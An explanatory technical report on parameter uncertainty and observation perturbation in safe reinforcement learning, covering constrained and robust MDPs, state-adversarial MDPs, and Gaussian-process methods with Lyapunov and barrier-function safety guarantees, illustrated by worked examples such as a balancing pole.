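# Parameter uncertainty and observation perturbation in safe reinforcement learning

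## What is a safe learned controller, and where can errors enter it?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains controllers to do a task well while staying within safety limits. A controller is a program that repeatedly takes in measurements of a system, such as a car, a drone or a patient on a ventilator, and picks an action. A *learned* controller gets its rule for picking actions from trial and error or from recorded experience, instead of from an engineer. It can break its limits, for example by steering a car over a lane line, because the model used to train it doesn't match how the system behaves. This is called parameter uncertainty. The same failure can happen because a measurement that arrives during operation is slightly off, which is called an observation perturbation.

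The most widely used definition of safe reinforcement learning, from *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), is broad. It covers learning to maximise expected reward in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, deployment or both. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) collects existing definitions and identifies four meanings of "safe": performing consistently across conditions, keeping to stated constraints, pursuing the objective the designers intended, and letting a human intervene. Only the constraint sense matters for what follows. Definitions of "robust" also vary. Some that the paper collects limit the word to uncertainty about how the environment behaves, while the paper's own definition extends it to uncertainty about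 any information the controller receives.

### One control step

Take a small vehicle driving down a straight track, and let time run in discrete steps. At step $t$ the vehicle has a true state $s_t$: its position, heading and speed. Sensors measure that state, and software turns the measurements into an observation $\tilde{s}_t$. The policy $\pi$, usually a neural network, takes the observation and returns a probability for each possible action. The controller draws an action $a_t$ from those probabilities, say a little left steering and more throttle, and the motors carry it out. Physics does the rest. The transition kernel $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and one of those states becomes $s_{t+1}$. Then the sensors measure again. In symbols:

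$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which the policy acts on the observation, but the next state follows from the true state. If a sensor reports a car 20 centimetres left of its true position, the policy steers as if the car were there, but the car moves from its true position.

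Standard presentations don't distinguish the observed state from the true state. For example, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez define a policy as a map from *states* to action probabilities, which implicitly assumes that every reading is exact.

### Rewards, costs and a budget

The mathematical frame for this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the transition kernel, a reward $r$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards further in the future. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the earlier history adds nothing. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total,

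$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.995$, a typical value, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

Nothing here mentions safety. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for every dangerous step, but then has to guess in advance how much speed a boundary crossing is worth. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) avoids the guess. It keeps a separate cost $c$ for each step and puts a ceiling on the expected total:

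$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le \kappa.$$

The ceiling $\kappa$ is the cost budget. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha et al., 2025) reports that this formulation has become the prevalent way to state safe reinforcement learning problems.

The vehicle on the track comes from a real benchmark task called Run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots on it in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. The reward at each step is the distance the robot has gained towards a far-off target, so moving faster earns more reward. The cost is 1 for each step outside the side boundaries, plus 1 for each step above a speed limit. The cost budget is 5, and a training run for the car lasts 200 steps. Ignoring discounting,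 a policy counts as safe only if it averages at most five violations per run, however fast it drives.

The budget limits only the average, so individual runs can far exceed it. Nine clean runs and one run with fifty violating steps also average five violating steps per run. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list stricter alternatives, such as limiting the probability that the total cost passes some threshold, or setting a limit that must hold at every step. Some hardware needs a limit at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where too much torque can instantly ruin the joints, and note that designers often enforce such hard limits with a separate safety filter outside the policy.

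A common way to train for a CMDP is to put a price on cost and let the price move. The learner maximises $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the price (a Lagrange multiplier). After each round of training, the algorithm compares the cost it has measured with the budget and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - \kappa)\big),$$

with $\alpha$ a small step size. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it.

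That update uses the cost measured under *nominal* conditions, meaning the transition kernel and unperturbed observations of training. A policy can meet its budget under these conditions, but the CMDP does not guarantee that it will still do so if a car's tyres are worn or its camera is a few centimetres out of line.

### Learning a model, or only a policy

Some controllers, called *model-based*, learn an explicit estimate of the transition kernel and use it to plan. The estimate is often a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction at each input and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. *Model-free* controllers, such as the one driving the car in Liu and colleagues' experiments, are trained without an explicit estimate of the transition kernel. That controller is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units that turns each observation into an action distribution.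 Its training algorithm also estimates future reward and cost, but not the transition kernel.

García and Fernández found that most of the safe methods they surveyed were model-free. They still thought models were key to progress in safety, because a controller with a model can predict the consequences of an action before taking it. But fitting an accurate model requires data, and exploring aggressively enough to collect it can itself cause a catastrophe. Many model-based methods also work poorly when there are many state variables.

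A model-free controller trained in a simulator is still subject to model error, because the simulator's physics is itself a model, though its errors are less visible. García and Fernández point out that a policy heavily optimised in simulation tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications, so it can score well by relying on what the simulator gets wrong.

### Where the errors enter

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than sixty tasks around this question. They write $P^0$ for the nominal transition kernel and insert what they call disruptors at different points of the loop. Grouped by what goes wrong, the entry points are these:

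| Place in the loop | Departure from nominal | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Transition kernel | $P$ differs from $P^0$ | wrong mass or friction, wind, simplified simulator physics |
| Observation | $\tilde{s}_t$ differs from $s_t$ | sensor noise, time delay, faulty perception software |
| Action | the machine does something other than $a_t$ | actuator noise, limited power, a broken motor |
| Reward | the learner receives a wrong $r_t$ | faulty measurement, deliberate tampering |

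This report covers the top two rows. The robust MDP is the standard formal model for a wrong transition kernel, and the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) is the standard one for a wrong observation. Reward errors affect a policy while it is still learning, because a finished policy normally takes no reward as input. Many action errors can be treated as kernel errors. For example, a motor that delivers 90% of the commanded torque behaves just like a correct motor in a vehicle with slightly different physics.

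Gu and colleagues argue that existing robust controllers are fragile partly because designers usually build a policy to withstand one type of disruption and test it on that same type.

### Where "parameter uncertainty" comes from

The phrase has a definite place in García and Fernández's classification of safe reinforcement learning. They divide the field into methods that change *what* the learner optimises and methods that change *how* it explores. The exploration branch covers outside help, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, and exploration steered by a measure of risk. The optimisation branch has four criteria:

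- a worst-case criterion, which ranks policies by their return in the worst scenario;
- a risk-sensitive criterion, which trades expected return against some measure of risk, such as variance;
- a constrained criterion, which is the CMDP;
- a remainder, drawn largely from finance.

The worst-case criterion covers both parameter uncertainty and inherent uncertainty, which is the randomness of a system whose probabilities the designer knows. In an example of inherent uncertainty from Matthias Heger's 1994 work, two policies have expected returns of $311 + 2\gamma$ and $310 + 2\gamma$. An ordinary learner picks the first because its expected return is higher. But the first policy's worst outcome is $44 + 2\gamma$, while the second's is $310 + 2\gamma$, so giving up one unit of expected return raises the worst-case return by 266 units. This example involves no error, since the designer knows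 the probabilities.

Under parameter uncertainty the designer does not know the odds. García and Fernández replace the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate kernels and ask for

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

A robust method finds each policy's worst result across the candidate transition kernels, then chooses the policy whose worst result is highest. The idea predates the survey, which cites work on uncertain transition probabilities going back to 2001.

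The formula protects the *reward*, while the cost budget belongs to the constrained criterion, a separate category in the scheme. A decade later, Kushwaha and colleagues still separate robust reinforcement learning, which deals with uncertainty, from safe reinforcement learning, which deals with explicit constraints. A method that meets a cost budget under the worst kernel in a set therefore has to combine two ideas that the classification separates. The scheme also has no category for wrong readings at run time. The survey's opening description has the learner perceive the state of the environment, with no mention of error.

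### Two things people call "data"

García and Fernández attribute model error to learning from "noisy data or insufficient training examples", which they say is typical. Liu and colleagues motivate their work by observing that "a small perturbation of the input data" may greatly change a neural network's output. These are different problems, because "data" in García and Fernández's survey means the record used to fit a model, while in Liu and colleagues' paper it means the readings a policy receives while it runs.

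A faulty speed sensor can introduce errors into the model or into the readings the controller acts on, depending on when it is used. Suppose the sensor reads 5% low while engineers record the driving data they will use to fit a model. The model will contain the error even if the finished car has a perfect sensor. If the recorded data are accurate and only the finished car has the faulty sensor, the model is unaffected but every speed reading is wrong. If the same fault is present both times, the errors may partly cancel, because the policy has learned to act on low readings.

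The senses differ in whether the numbers are used to fit a model or to choose the next action. Timing isn't a reliable way to tell them apart. Xu and colleagues describe attacks on observations during both training and testing, and a controller that keeps learning after deployment adds its current readings to the record it later learns from.

### Random errors and worst-case errors

Both kinds of error can be random or worst-case. For observations, Gu and colleagues' benchmark offers random noise from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) or a uniform distribution between two limits. This noise is drawn without regard to how the policy will respond to it.

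A worst-case perturbation is the most harmful one within a fixed size. Liu and colleagues allow any perturbed observation within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one,

$$B^{\epsilon}_p(s) = \{\, s' : \|s' - s\|_p \le \epsilon \,\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius and $p$ fixes how to measure distance. Their experiments limit the largest change to any single number in the observation, to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the four-legged "ant". An imagined adversary then picks the point in that set that does the most harm.

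The adversary is sometimes a real attacker, but more often it is a device for obtaining a bound. Xu and colleagues note that many methods designed for natural uncertainty still train against an artificial adversary, and Liu and colleagues include ordinary sensor noise and perception errors among the things their adversary can represent. A policy that stays within its budget under the worst perturbations in the set also stays within it under all the others.

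Worst-case errors can do much more harm than random errors with the same size limit, partly because worst-case errors can push the car in the same direction at every step. Zero-mean noise pushes it left at one step and right at the next, so much of the effect cancels. A worst-case error can make the car appear 0.05 closer to the centre than it is at every step, so the car settles 0.05 closer to the boundary and stays there. The difference in harm also depends on the observation's dimension. With twenty numbers in the observation, the allowed errors form a box with about a million corners. A smooth policy responds almost linearly over such a small box, so the most harmful error is at or near one particular corner, and a random draw will hardly ever land close to it.

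A worst-case guarantee covers only errors within a chosen radius. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some readings will eventually fall outside any finite radius, and the guarantee does not apply to them.

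## How does an error in the model differ from an error in the observation?

A robust MDP places the error in the transition kernel. An imagined adversary picks the worst kernel in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the policy reads the true state:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad P \in \mathcal{P}.$$

A state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) places the error in the reading. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proposed it to study sensor errors and attacks on neural-network policies. The kernel $P$ stays fixed, and the adversary is a function $\nu$ that takes the true state and returns the state that the policy will read:

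$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \nu(s) \in B(s).$$

The set $B(s)$ contains every reading that the adversary $\nu$ may substitute for the true state $s$. It can be, for example, the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $s$. Zhang and colleagues assume that $\nu$ depends only on the present state and stays the same over time. This assumption fits many attacks on a trained network, which compute the same perturbation whenever the same state comes up, but not a drifting sensor, whose error changes over time even when the state is the same.

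In both models, the adversary chooses after seeing the policy, and in their basic versions it tries to lower the reward. Cost matters more for safety, so Liu and colleagues also define an adversary that perturbs readings to raise the expected cost. They prove that a most harmful adversary of this kind exists for any fixed policy.

| | Robust MDP | SA-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary chooses | a kernel $P$ from $\mathcal{P}$ | a reading $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$ |
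| The policy reads | the true state $s$ | $\nu(s)$ |
| The next state follows from | $s$, under the chosen kernel | $s$, under the fixed kernel |
| More training data | shrinks $\mathcal{P}$ | leaves $B(s)$ as it was |

### What more data changes

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, gives a formula for how fast an uncertainty set shrinks. Suppose the record contains $n$ occasions on which the system was in state $s$ and the controller took action $a$. The share of those occasions that led to each next state gives an estimate $\hat{p}$ of the transition probabilities. Iyengar's set contains every distribution close enough to that estimate:

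$$\mathcal{P}_{sa} = \Big\{\, p : D(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) \le \frac{F^{-1}_{|S|-1}(\omega)}{2n} \,\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ is relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, $\omega$ is the confidence the designer wants, and $F_{|S|-1}$ is the chi-squared distribution function with one degree of freedom fewer than there are states. With ten states and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about $16.9/2n$. By Pinsker's inequality, the estimated probability of any given outcome could then be off by about 0.21 after 100 occasions and by about 0.021 after 10,000.

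More data does not narrow $B(s)$, because its width describes the error of the sensor on the finished machine. A GPS receiver is just as inaccurate after a million more recorded drives. Engineers can narrow $B(s)$ by calibrating the sensor or buying a better one, but that is separate from fitting the kernel.

More data doesn't remove every model error either. Iyengar's formula assumes that the kernel stays the same, but a car's tyres may have worn since engineers recorded the data. A model of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, also stays wrong however much data it gets.

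### One controller, two errors

A system with a single number for its state shows how differently the two errors behave. Let $x$ be the lean of a balancing pole, with a safety limit of $|x| \le 0.05$ at every step. Let $u$ be the controller's push, and let $\delta$ be the error in its reading of $x$. The next state $x^+$ is

$$x^+ = ax + bu, \qquad u = -k(x + \delta).$$

In this example $a$ is a physical constant, not an action. Take $a = 1.2$, $b = 1$ and $k = 1.1$. Without any push, the lean grows by a fifth at each step. Substituting the push into the first equation gives

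$$x^+ = (a - bk)\,x - bk\,\delta.$$

Suppose first that the readings are perfect and the model is wrong, so that $\delta = 0$ and $a$ could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3. Each step multiplies the lean by $a - 1.1$, which lies between 0 and 0.2. Even at $a = 1.3$, a pole that starts at the limit goes from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. The lean shrinks towards zero and stays within the limit for every $a$ in the range.

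Now suppose the designer knows that $a$ is exactly 1.2, but the sensor reads 0.05 too high. The equation becomes $x^+ = 0.1x - 0.055$. A pole that starts upright goes to $-0.055$, then $-0.0605$, then $-0.06105$, and settles at $-0.055/0.9 \approx -0.061$. It exceeds the limit on the first step and stays beyond it. Once the pole has settled, the sensor reads about $-0.011$, well inside the limit, so an alarm that compared readings with the limit would not go off.

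An error in the model is multiplied by the lean $x$, while an error in the observation is multiplied by the constant $bk$. If the true $a$ differs from 1.2 by 0.1, the predicted next lean is off by $0.1x$, which is 0.005 at the limit and zero when the pole is upright. The controller keeps pushing $x$ towards zero, so it also shrinks the effect of the model error. The reading error adds $bk\delta = 0.055$ to every step, whatever $x$ is, so the controller pushes even when the pole is upright and the right push is zero.

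No controller, even one with a perfect model, can guarantee staying within the limit in this case. Suppose the first reading is 0 and could be off by 0.05 in either direction, so the true lean could be $0.05$ or $-0.05$. The controller must choose one push for both, and after that push the two possible leans are $1.2 \times 0.1 = 0.12$ apart. At least one of them is therefore 0.06 or more from upright, which breaks the limit. The controller above stays within the limit as long as the reading error is below about 0.041, and no controller can guarantee this for errors above about 0.042.

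Some model errors do push the pole past the limit. If $a$ were above 2.1, each step would multiply the lean by more than 1 and the pole would fall. A steady wind missing from the model would also shift the resting point, because its push doesn't depend on $x$. The two errors can make each other worse. With the sensor reading 0.05 too high, the pole settles at $-0.055$ if $a = 1.1$ and at $-0.069$ if $a = 1.3$. Learning $a$ exactly narrows that range to a single value, $-0.061$, which is still unsafe.

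### When a robust MDP has a simple solution

The two problems also differ in what kind of policy can solve them. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some *stationary deterministic* policy is always optimal. Such a policy always takes the same action in a given state, without using memory or randomness.

Robust MDPs keep this property if the uncertainty set has a certain shape. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls a set *(s,a)-rectangular* if it is a product of separate sets, one for each pair of a state and an action:

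$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

The adversary can then pick the worst probabilities for each pair independently. The range of $a$ in the pole example isn't rectangular, because the same constant applies at every lean. A rectangular version would let the adversary use 1.3 at one lean and 1.1 at another. The controller would still be safe, since no step could multiply the lean by more than 0.2.

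With a rectangular set, the best worst-case value $V(s)$ from each state solves a version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for MDPs:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big].$$

For each action, the inner minimum is a single number. A policy that randomises gets a weighted average of these numbers, which can't exceed the largest, so always taking the action with the largest number does at least as well. Grand-Clément proves that a single such policy is optimal from every starting state if there are finitely many states and actions and the set is compact (closed and bounded).

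Iyengar proved the recursion in the 2002 report, later published in a journal as Iyengar (2005). In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) were likewise concerned that optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which designers often estimate badly. Iyengar credits an earlier report of theirs with a version of the recursion and the first efficient ways to compute the inner minimum, but objects that they did not prove that the recursion gives the right value or recognise that this depends on rectangularity.

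Without rectangularity, the best policy can need memory even when the uncertainty set is very small. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and then the system returns to the start. There are only two candidate kernels, which differ in which action leads to the good state. The best policy without memory flips a coin every time, which is worth about 24.9 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy with memory flips a coin once, sees where it ended up, and picks the good action from then on, which is worth about 49.3.

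Making this set (s,a)-rectangular would restore the simple theory, but the adversary could then send *both* actions to the bad state, which neither original kernel does, and every policy would have a worst-case value of 0. Iyengar acknowledges that rectangularity isn't always appropriate. It is less of a problem if the designer considers only stationary policies, because a stationary policy has the same worst-case value whether the adversary fixes the probabilities once or chooses them again at every visit.

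Randomised policies can also be necessary with less restrictive sets. An *s-rectangular* set lets the adversary choose transition probabilities separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) cites an example where every optimal policy is randomised.

### An SA-MDP with no optimal policy

Zhang and colleagues show that an SA-MDP can lack a simple solution even when its kernel is known exactly. Their example has three states, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the system in its current state, and "move" takes it from $S_1$ to $S_2$, from $S_2$ to $S_3$, or from $S_3$ back to $S_1$. (These transitions match the paper's rewards and values; its printed list of transitions is inconsistent with them for $S_2$ and $S_3$.) Moving from $S_1$ earns 1, staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$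 earns 1, and everything else earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100. The adversary may report any state as any other.

| Policy | Readings | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in $S_1$, stay in $S_2$ and $S_3$ | correct | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy | worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | worst case | 0 | 100 | 100 |
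| Always move | worst case | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin in every state | worst case | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that is perfect with correct readings earns nothing under the adversary. When the system is in $S_1$, the adversary reports $S_2$, so the policy stays when it should move. When the system is in $S_2$ or $S_3$, the adversary reports $S_1$, so the policy moves when it should stay. Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, and all six earn nothing because the adversary can always report a state that triggers the wrong action.

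The other two deterministic policies are "always stay", which earns 0 from $S_1$, and "always move", which earns about 33 from each state. Neither matches the coin flip from every state. So no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin flip from every state, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one that does.

Randomising doesn't produce an optimal policy either, if "optimal" means at least as good as every other policy from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, because "always stay" does, so it would have to stay whenever it reads $S_2$ or $S_3$. It would also have to earn something from $S_1$, because the coin flip does, so it would sometimes have to move when it reads $S_1$. But the adversary can report $S_1$ while the system is in $S_2$ or $S_3$. The policy will then sometimes move when it should stay, and its value from those states drops below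 100. Therefore, no stationary policy that uses only the current reading can be optimal in this sense. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves that the same failure can occur when several agents act together.

This happens because the policy can no longer choose separately for each true state. According to Grand-Clément, ordinary MDPs are tractable largely because a policy's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. In an SA-MDP, the policy's choice for the observation $S_1$ may apply in any state that the adversary can report as $S_1$.

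This result rules out only a policy that is best from *every* state at once. If the starting state is fixed and there are finitely many states and actions, a best stationary policy exists. In this example, the adversary can always report the same state, so reacting to the reported state gains nothing, and only the probability of staying matters. Starting from $S_1$, the best choice is to stay with a probability of about 0.9, which is worth 60.7. The same policy is worth only 65.9 from $S_2$ and 63.4 from $S_3$, where "always stay" would be worth 100. A designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most.

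The example is also extreme, because a reading that could come from any state carries no information. Zhang and colleagues say $B(s)$ is usually a set of states near $s$, such as the readings a sensor could give within its error bounds. The example proves that optimal policies can fail to exist, but doesn't show how often this happens when perturbations are small.

Measuring how bad things can get for a *given* policy is much easier. With the policy fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its "actions" are the readings it reports. Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy's worst-case value solves

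$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s') \,\big],$$

and that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the answer. The reading $\hat{s}$ appears only inside the policy, while the kernel and the reward use the true state $s$. The difficulty lies in searching for the best policy, since each change to the policy can change the worst adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that Zhang and colleagues gave no explicit algorithm for solving an SA-MDP.

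### Why a known noise model is a different problem

Control theory has a standard model for imperfect readings, the partially observable MDP (POMDP). It adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and the probability $p(o \mid s)$ of each observation $o$ in each state $s$. A controller that knows these probabilities can combine its past readings and actions into an estimate of the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* notes that this is why optimal policies for POMDPs typically depend on history.

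Zhang and colleagues treat the SA-MDP as a separate problem from the POMDP because a POMDP's fixed observation probabilities can't represent a worst case. Those probabilities stay the same whichever policy the designer picks, whereas the adversary in an SA-MDP picks the perturbation after seeing the policy, so different policies can face different perturbations.

In the three-state example, suppose the sensor always reports $S_1$ as $S_2$, and reports both $S_2$ and $S_3$ as $S_1$. These readings reduced the best ordinary policy to 0. A designer who knows about them in advance can use a policy that moves on reading $S_2$ and stays on reading $S_1$, which earns 100 from every state. The misreporting does no harm when it is known and fixed, but the adversary would respond to the new policy by changing its reports.

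The pole example has an intermediate case. If the designer knows that the sensor reads 0.05 too high, the controller can subtract 0.05. If the error is constant but unknown, a controller that remembers its last reading can work it out. Write $y_t$ for the reading at step $t$. Since $y_t = x_t + \delta$ and $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t$,

$$\delta = \frac{1.2\,y_t + u_t - y_{t+1}}{0.2}.$$

When the pole starts upright, the sensor reads 0.05, the controller pushes by $-0.055$, and the next reading is $-0.005$. The formula gives the correct error, $(0.06 - 0.055 + 0.005)/0.2 = 0.05$. The pole has already broken its limit by then, but the controller can bring it back within the limit and keep it there. This calculation relies on an accurate value of $a$, so a good model helps against a constant reading error if the controller has memory. The calculation fails if the error can change between steps,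 because each new reading then adds an unknown.

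## How do controllers that learn a model guard against its errors?

In the balancing-pole example, the designer knew everything about how the pole moves except one constant. On a real machine, the unknown is often a whole function, because friction, drag and flexing parts change the next state in ways nobody has a formula for. Controllers that learn a model estimate this function from recorded transitions, and they also estimate how wrong that estimate could be in each state. They then allow only actions that would still be safe if the model were wrong by that much. Most of the guarantees use a Gaussian process as the model.

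### Predictions with a margin of error

Designers usually start with a rough model, such as textbook equations without friction. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, write the dynamics as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t)\,a_t + d(s_t),$$

where $f$ and $g$ make up the rough model and $d$ is whatever it leaves out. Subtracting the rough prediction from the next state in the record gives one noisy measurement of $d$. From $n$ such measurements, collected in a list $y$, a Gaussian process computes a mean and a variance for $d$ at any state $s$:

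$$\mu(s) = k_s^{\top}(K + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(s) = k(s,s) - k_s^{\top}(K + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 I)^{-1} k_s.$$

The designer chooses the *kernel* $k(s,s')$, a function that sets how closely the values of $d$ at two states should agree. $K$ contains the kernel's values for every pair of recorded states, and $k_s$ contains its values between $s$ and each recorded state. A common choice is $k(s,s') = \alpha^2 \exp(-\|s-s'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the state must move before $d$ changes much.

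Suppose there is a single measurement, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\ell = 1$ and measurement noise of 0.01. At the measured state, $\sigma$ is 0.010. One unit away it is 0.080, and three units away it is 0.100, the same as with no data.

Safety arguments turn $\sigma$ into a bound. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, assume that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

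$$\|s_{t+1} - \mu_n(s_t,a_t)\|_1 \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)$$

for all states, all actions and every amount of data $n$ at once. Here $\mu_n$ predicts the whole next state, and $\beta_n$ is a multiplier that makes the interval wide enough. The bound allows for random noise in the record, though not for a record that someone has corrupted.

If a system has a limit of 1.0 and the model predicts a next state of 0.8 with $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\beta = 2$, the true next state lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The controller can certify the action because even the worst value, 0.9, is below the limit. With the same prediction but $\sigma = 0.12$, the worst value would be 1.04, and the controller would have to reject the action.

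### A certified region that grows with data

Staying under the limit for one step isn't enough, since the next state may be one from which no action is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues deal with this by using a *Lyapunov function* $v$, which is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If every step lowers $v$ from every state where $v(s) \le c$, the system never leaves that set and eventually reaches the goal. For a mechanical system, the total energy is often a suitable $v$. The controller doesn't know the next state exactly, so it has to check that $v$ falls even at the unfavourable edge of the interval:

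$$v(\mu_n) + L_v\,\beta_n\sigma_n < v(s),$$

where $L_v$ is the steepest slope of $v$.

Let $v(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, so that $L_v = 2$. Suppose the system is at $x = 0.95$, where $v = 0.9025$, and the model again predicts $0.8 \pm 0.1$. The next value of $v$ is at most $0.64 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.84$, so $v$ falls and the state passes. With $\sigma = 0.1$ instead of 0.05, the bound would be 1.04 and the state would fail.

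A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid on which every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point. To cover the states in between, $v$ must fall by more than $L_{\Delta}\tau$ at each grid point, with

$$L_{\Delta} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v.$$

Here $L_f$ is the most the next state can change per unit of change in the state or action, and $L_\pi$ is the policy sensitivity. With $L_f = 1.2$ and $L_\pi = 0.5$, $L_\Delta$ is 5.6. The margin at $x = 0.95$ is 0.0625, so $\tau$ must be below about 0.011, which takes about 90 grid points. The same spacing in four dimensions takes more than 65 million. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the method scales badly and suggest refining the grid only where necessary.

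Learning then repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy on the current model, with a penalty wherever the worst-case $v$ fails to fall.
2. Find the largest $c$ for which every grid point with $v(s) \le c$ passes the check. This set is the certified region.
3. Among the state-action pairs whose worst-case next state is still inside the region, find the one with the widest interval. Drive the system there and record what happens.
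4. Refit the Gaussian process with the new measurement.

The exploratory action in step 3 only has to keep the system inside the region, where the certified policy can bring it back, and doesn't have to lower $v$. Each measurement lowers $\sigma$ nearby, so more states pass the check and the region grows.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified region always lies inside the true safe region and no measurement takes the system out of it. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm can also safely explore at least as much as an idealised learner that knows the next value of $v$ to within a small error. The proof requires a Lyapunov function, known Lipschitz constants, a fully observable state and a starting policy that is safe in some small region.

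They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The rough model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown much larger and was still inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. This version lacks the exploration guarantee. It also fixes $\beta$ at 2, so the bound holds with high probability at each state separately instead of at all states together.

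### Correcting a policy's actions

A Lyapunov function requires the system to head for one goal state, which doesn't suit a car in traffic. Cheng and colleagues use a *barrier function* $h$ instead, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller may go anywhere in the set as long as it doesn't approach the edge too fast:

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

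With $\eta = 1$, the next state only has to be in the safe set. With $\eta = 0.5$, each step may use up at most half of the remaining distance.

At every step, an ordinary model-free policy proposes an action, and a small optimisation program finds the smallest correction that makes the condition hold at the unfavourable edge of the Gaussian-process interval. For the limit of 1.0, let $h(x) = 1 - x$ and suppose the system is at 0.7. The policy proposes an action with a predicted next state of $0.8 \pm 0.1$, so $h$ could drop from 0.3 to 0.1. This is acceptable with $\eta = 1$. With $\eta = 0.5$, $h$ must stay at 0.15 or more, so the worst next state can be at most 0.85, and the program corrects the action to lower the predicted state by 0.05.

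The program is quick to solve because Cheng and colleagues use only linear barrier functions and let the unknown part $d$ depend on the state alone, so a correction doesn't change $\sigma$. If the motor is too weak for any action to satisfy the condition, the program picks the action that comes closest to satisfying it. Each new policy in training builds on the actions the system took, including earlier corrections, so training centres on safe behaviour.

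In the first test, the rough model of a pendulum had a mass and length 40% too high, and the safe set was any angle within 1 radian of upright. Two standard model-free algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, let the pendulum swing far outside that range while learning. With the corrections, it stayed within the range under both algorithms. The corrections held the pendulum near the edge of the safe set under the first policy, and were zero by the end of training.

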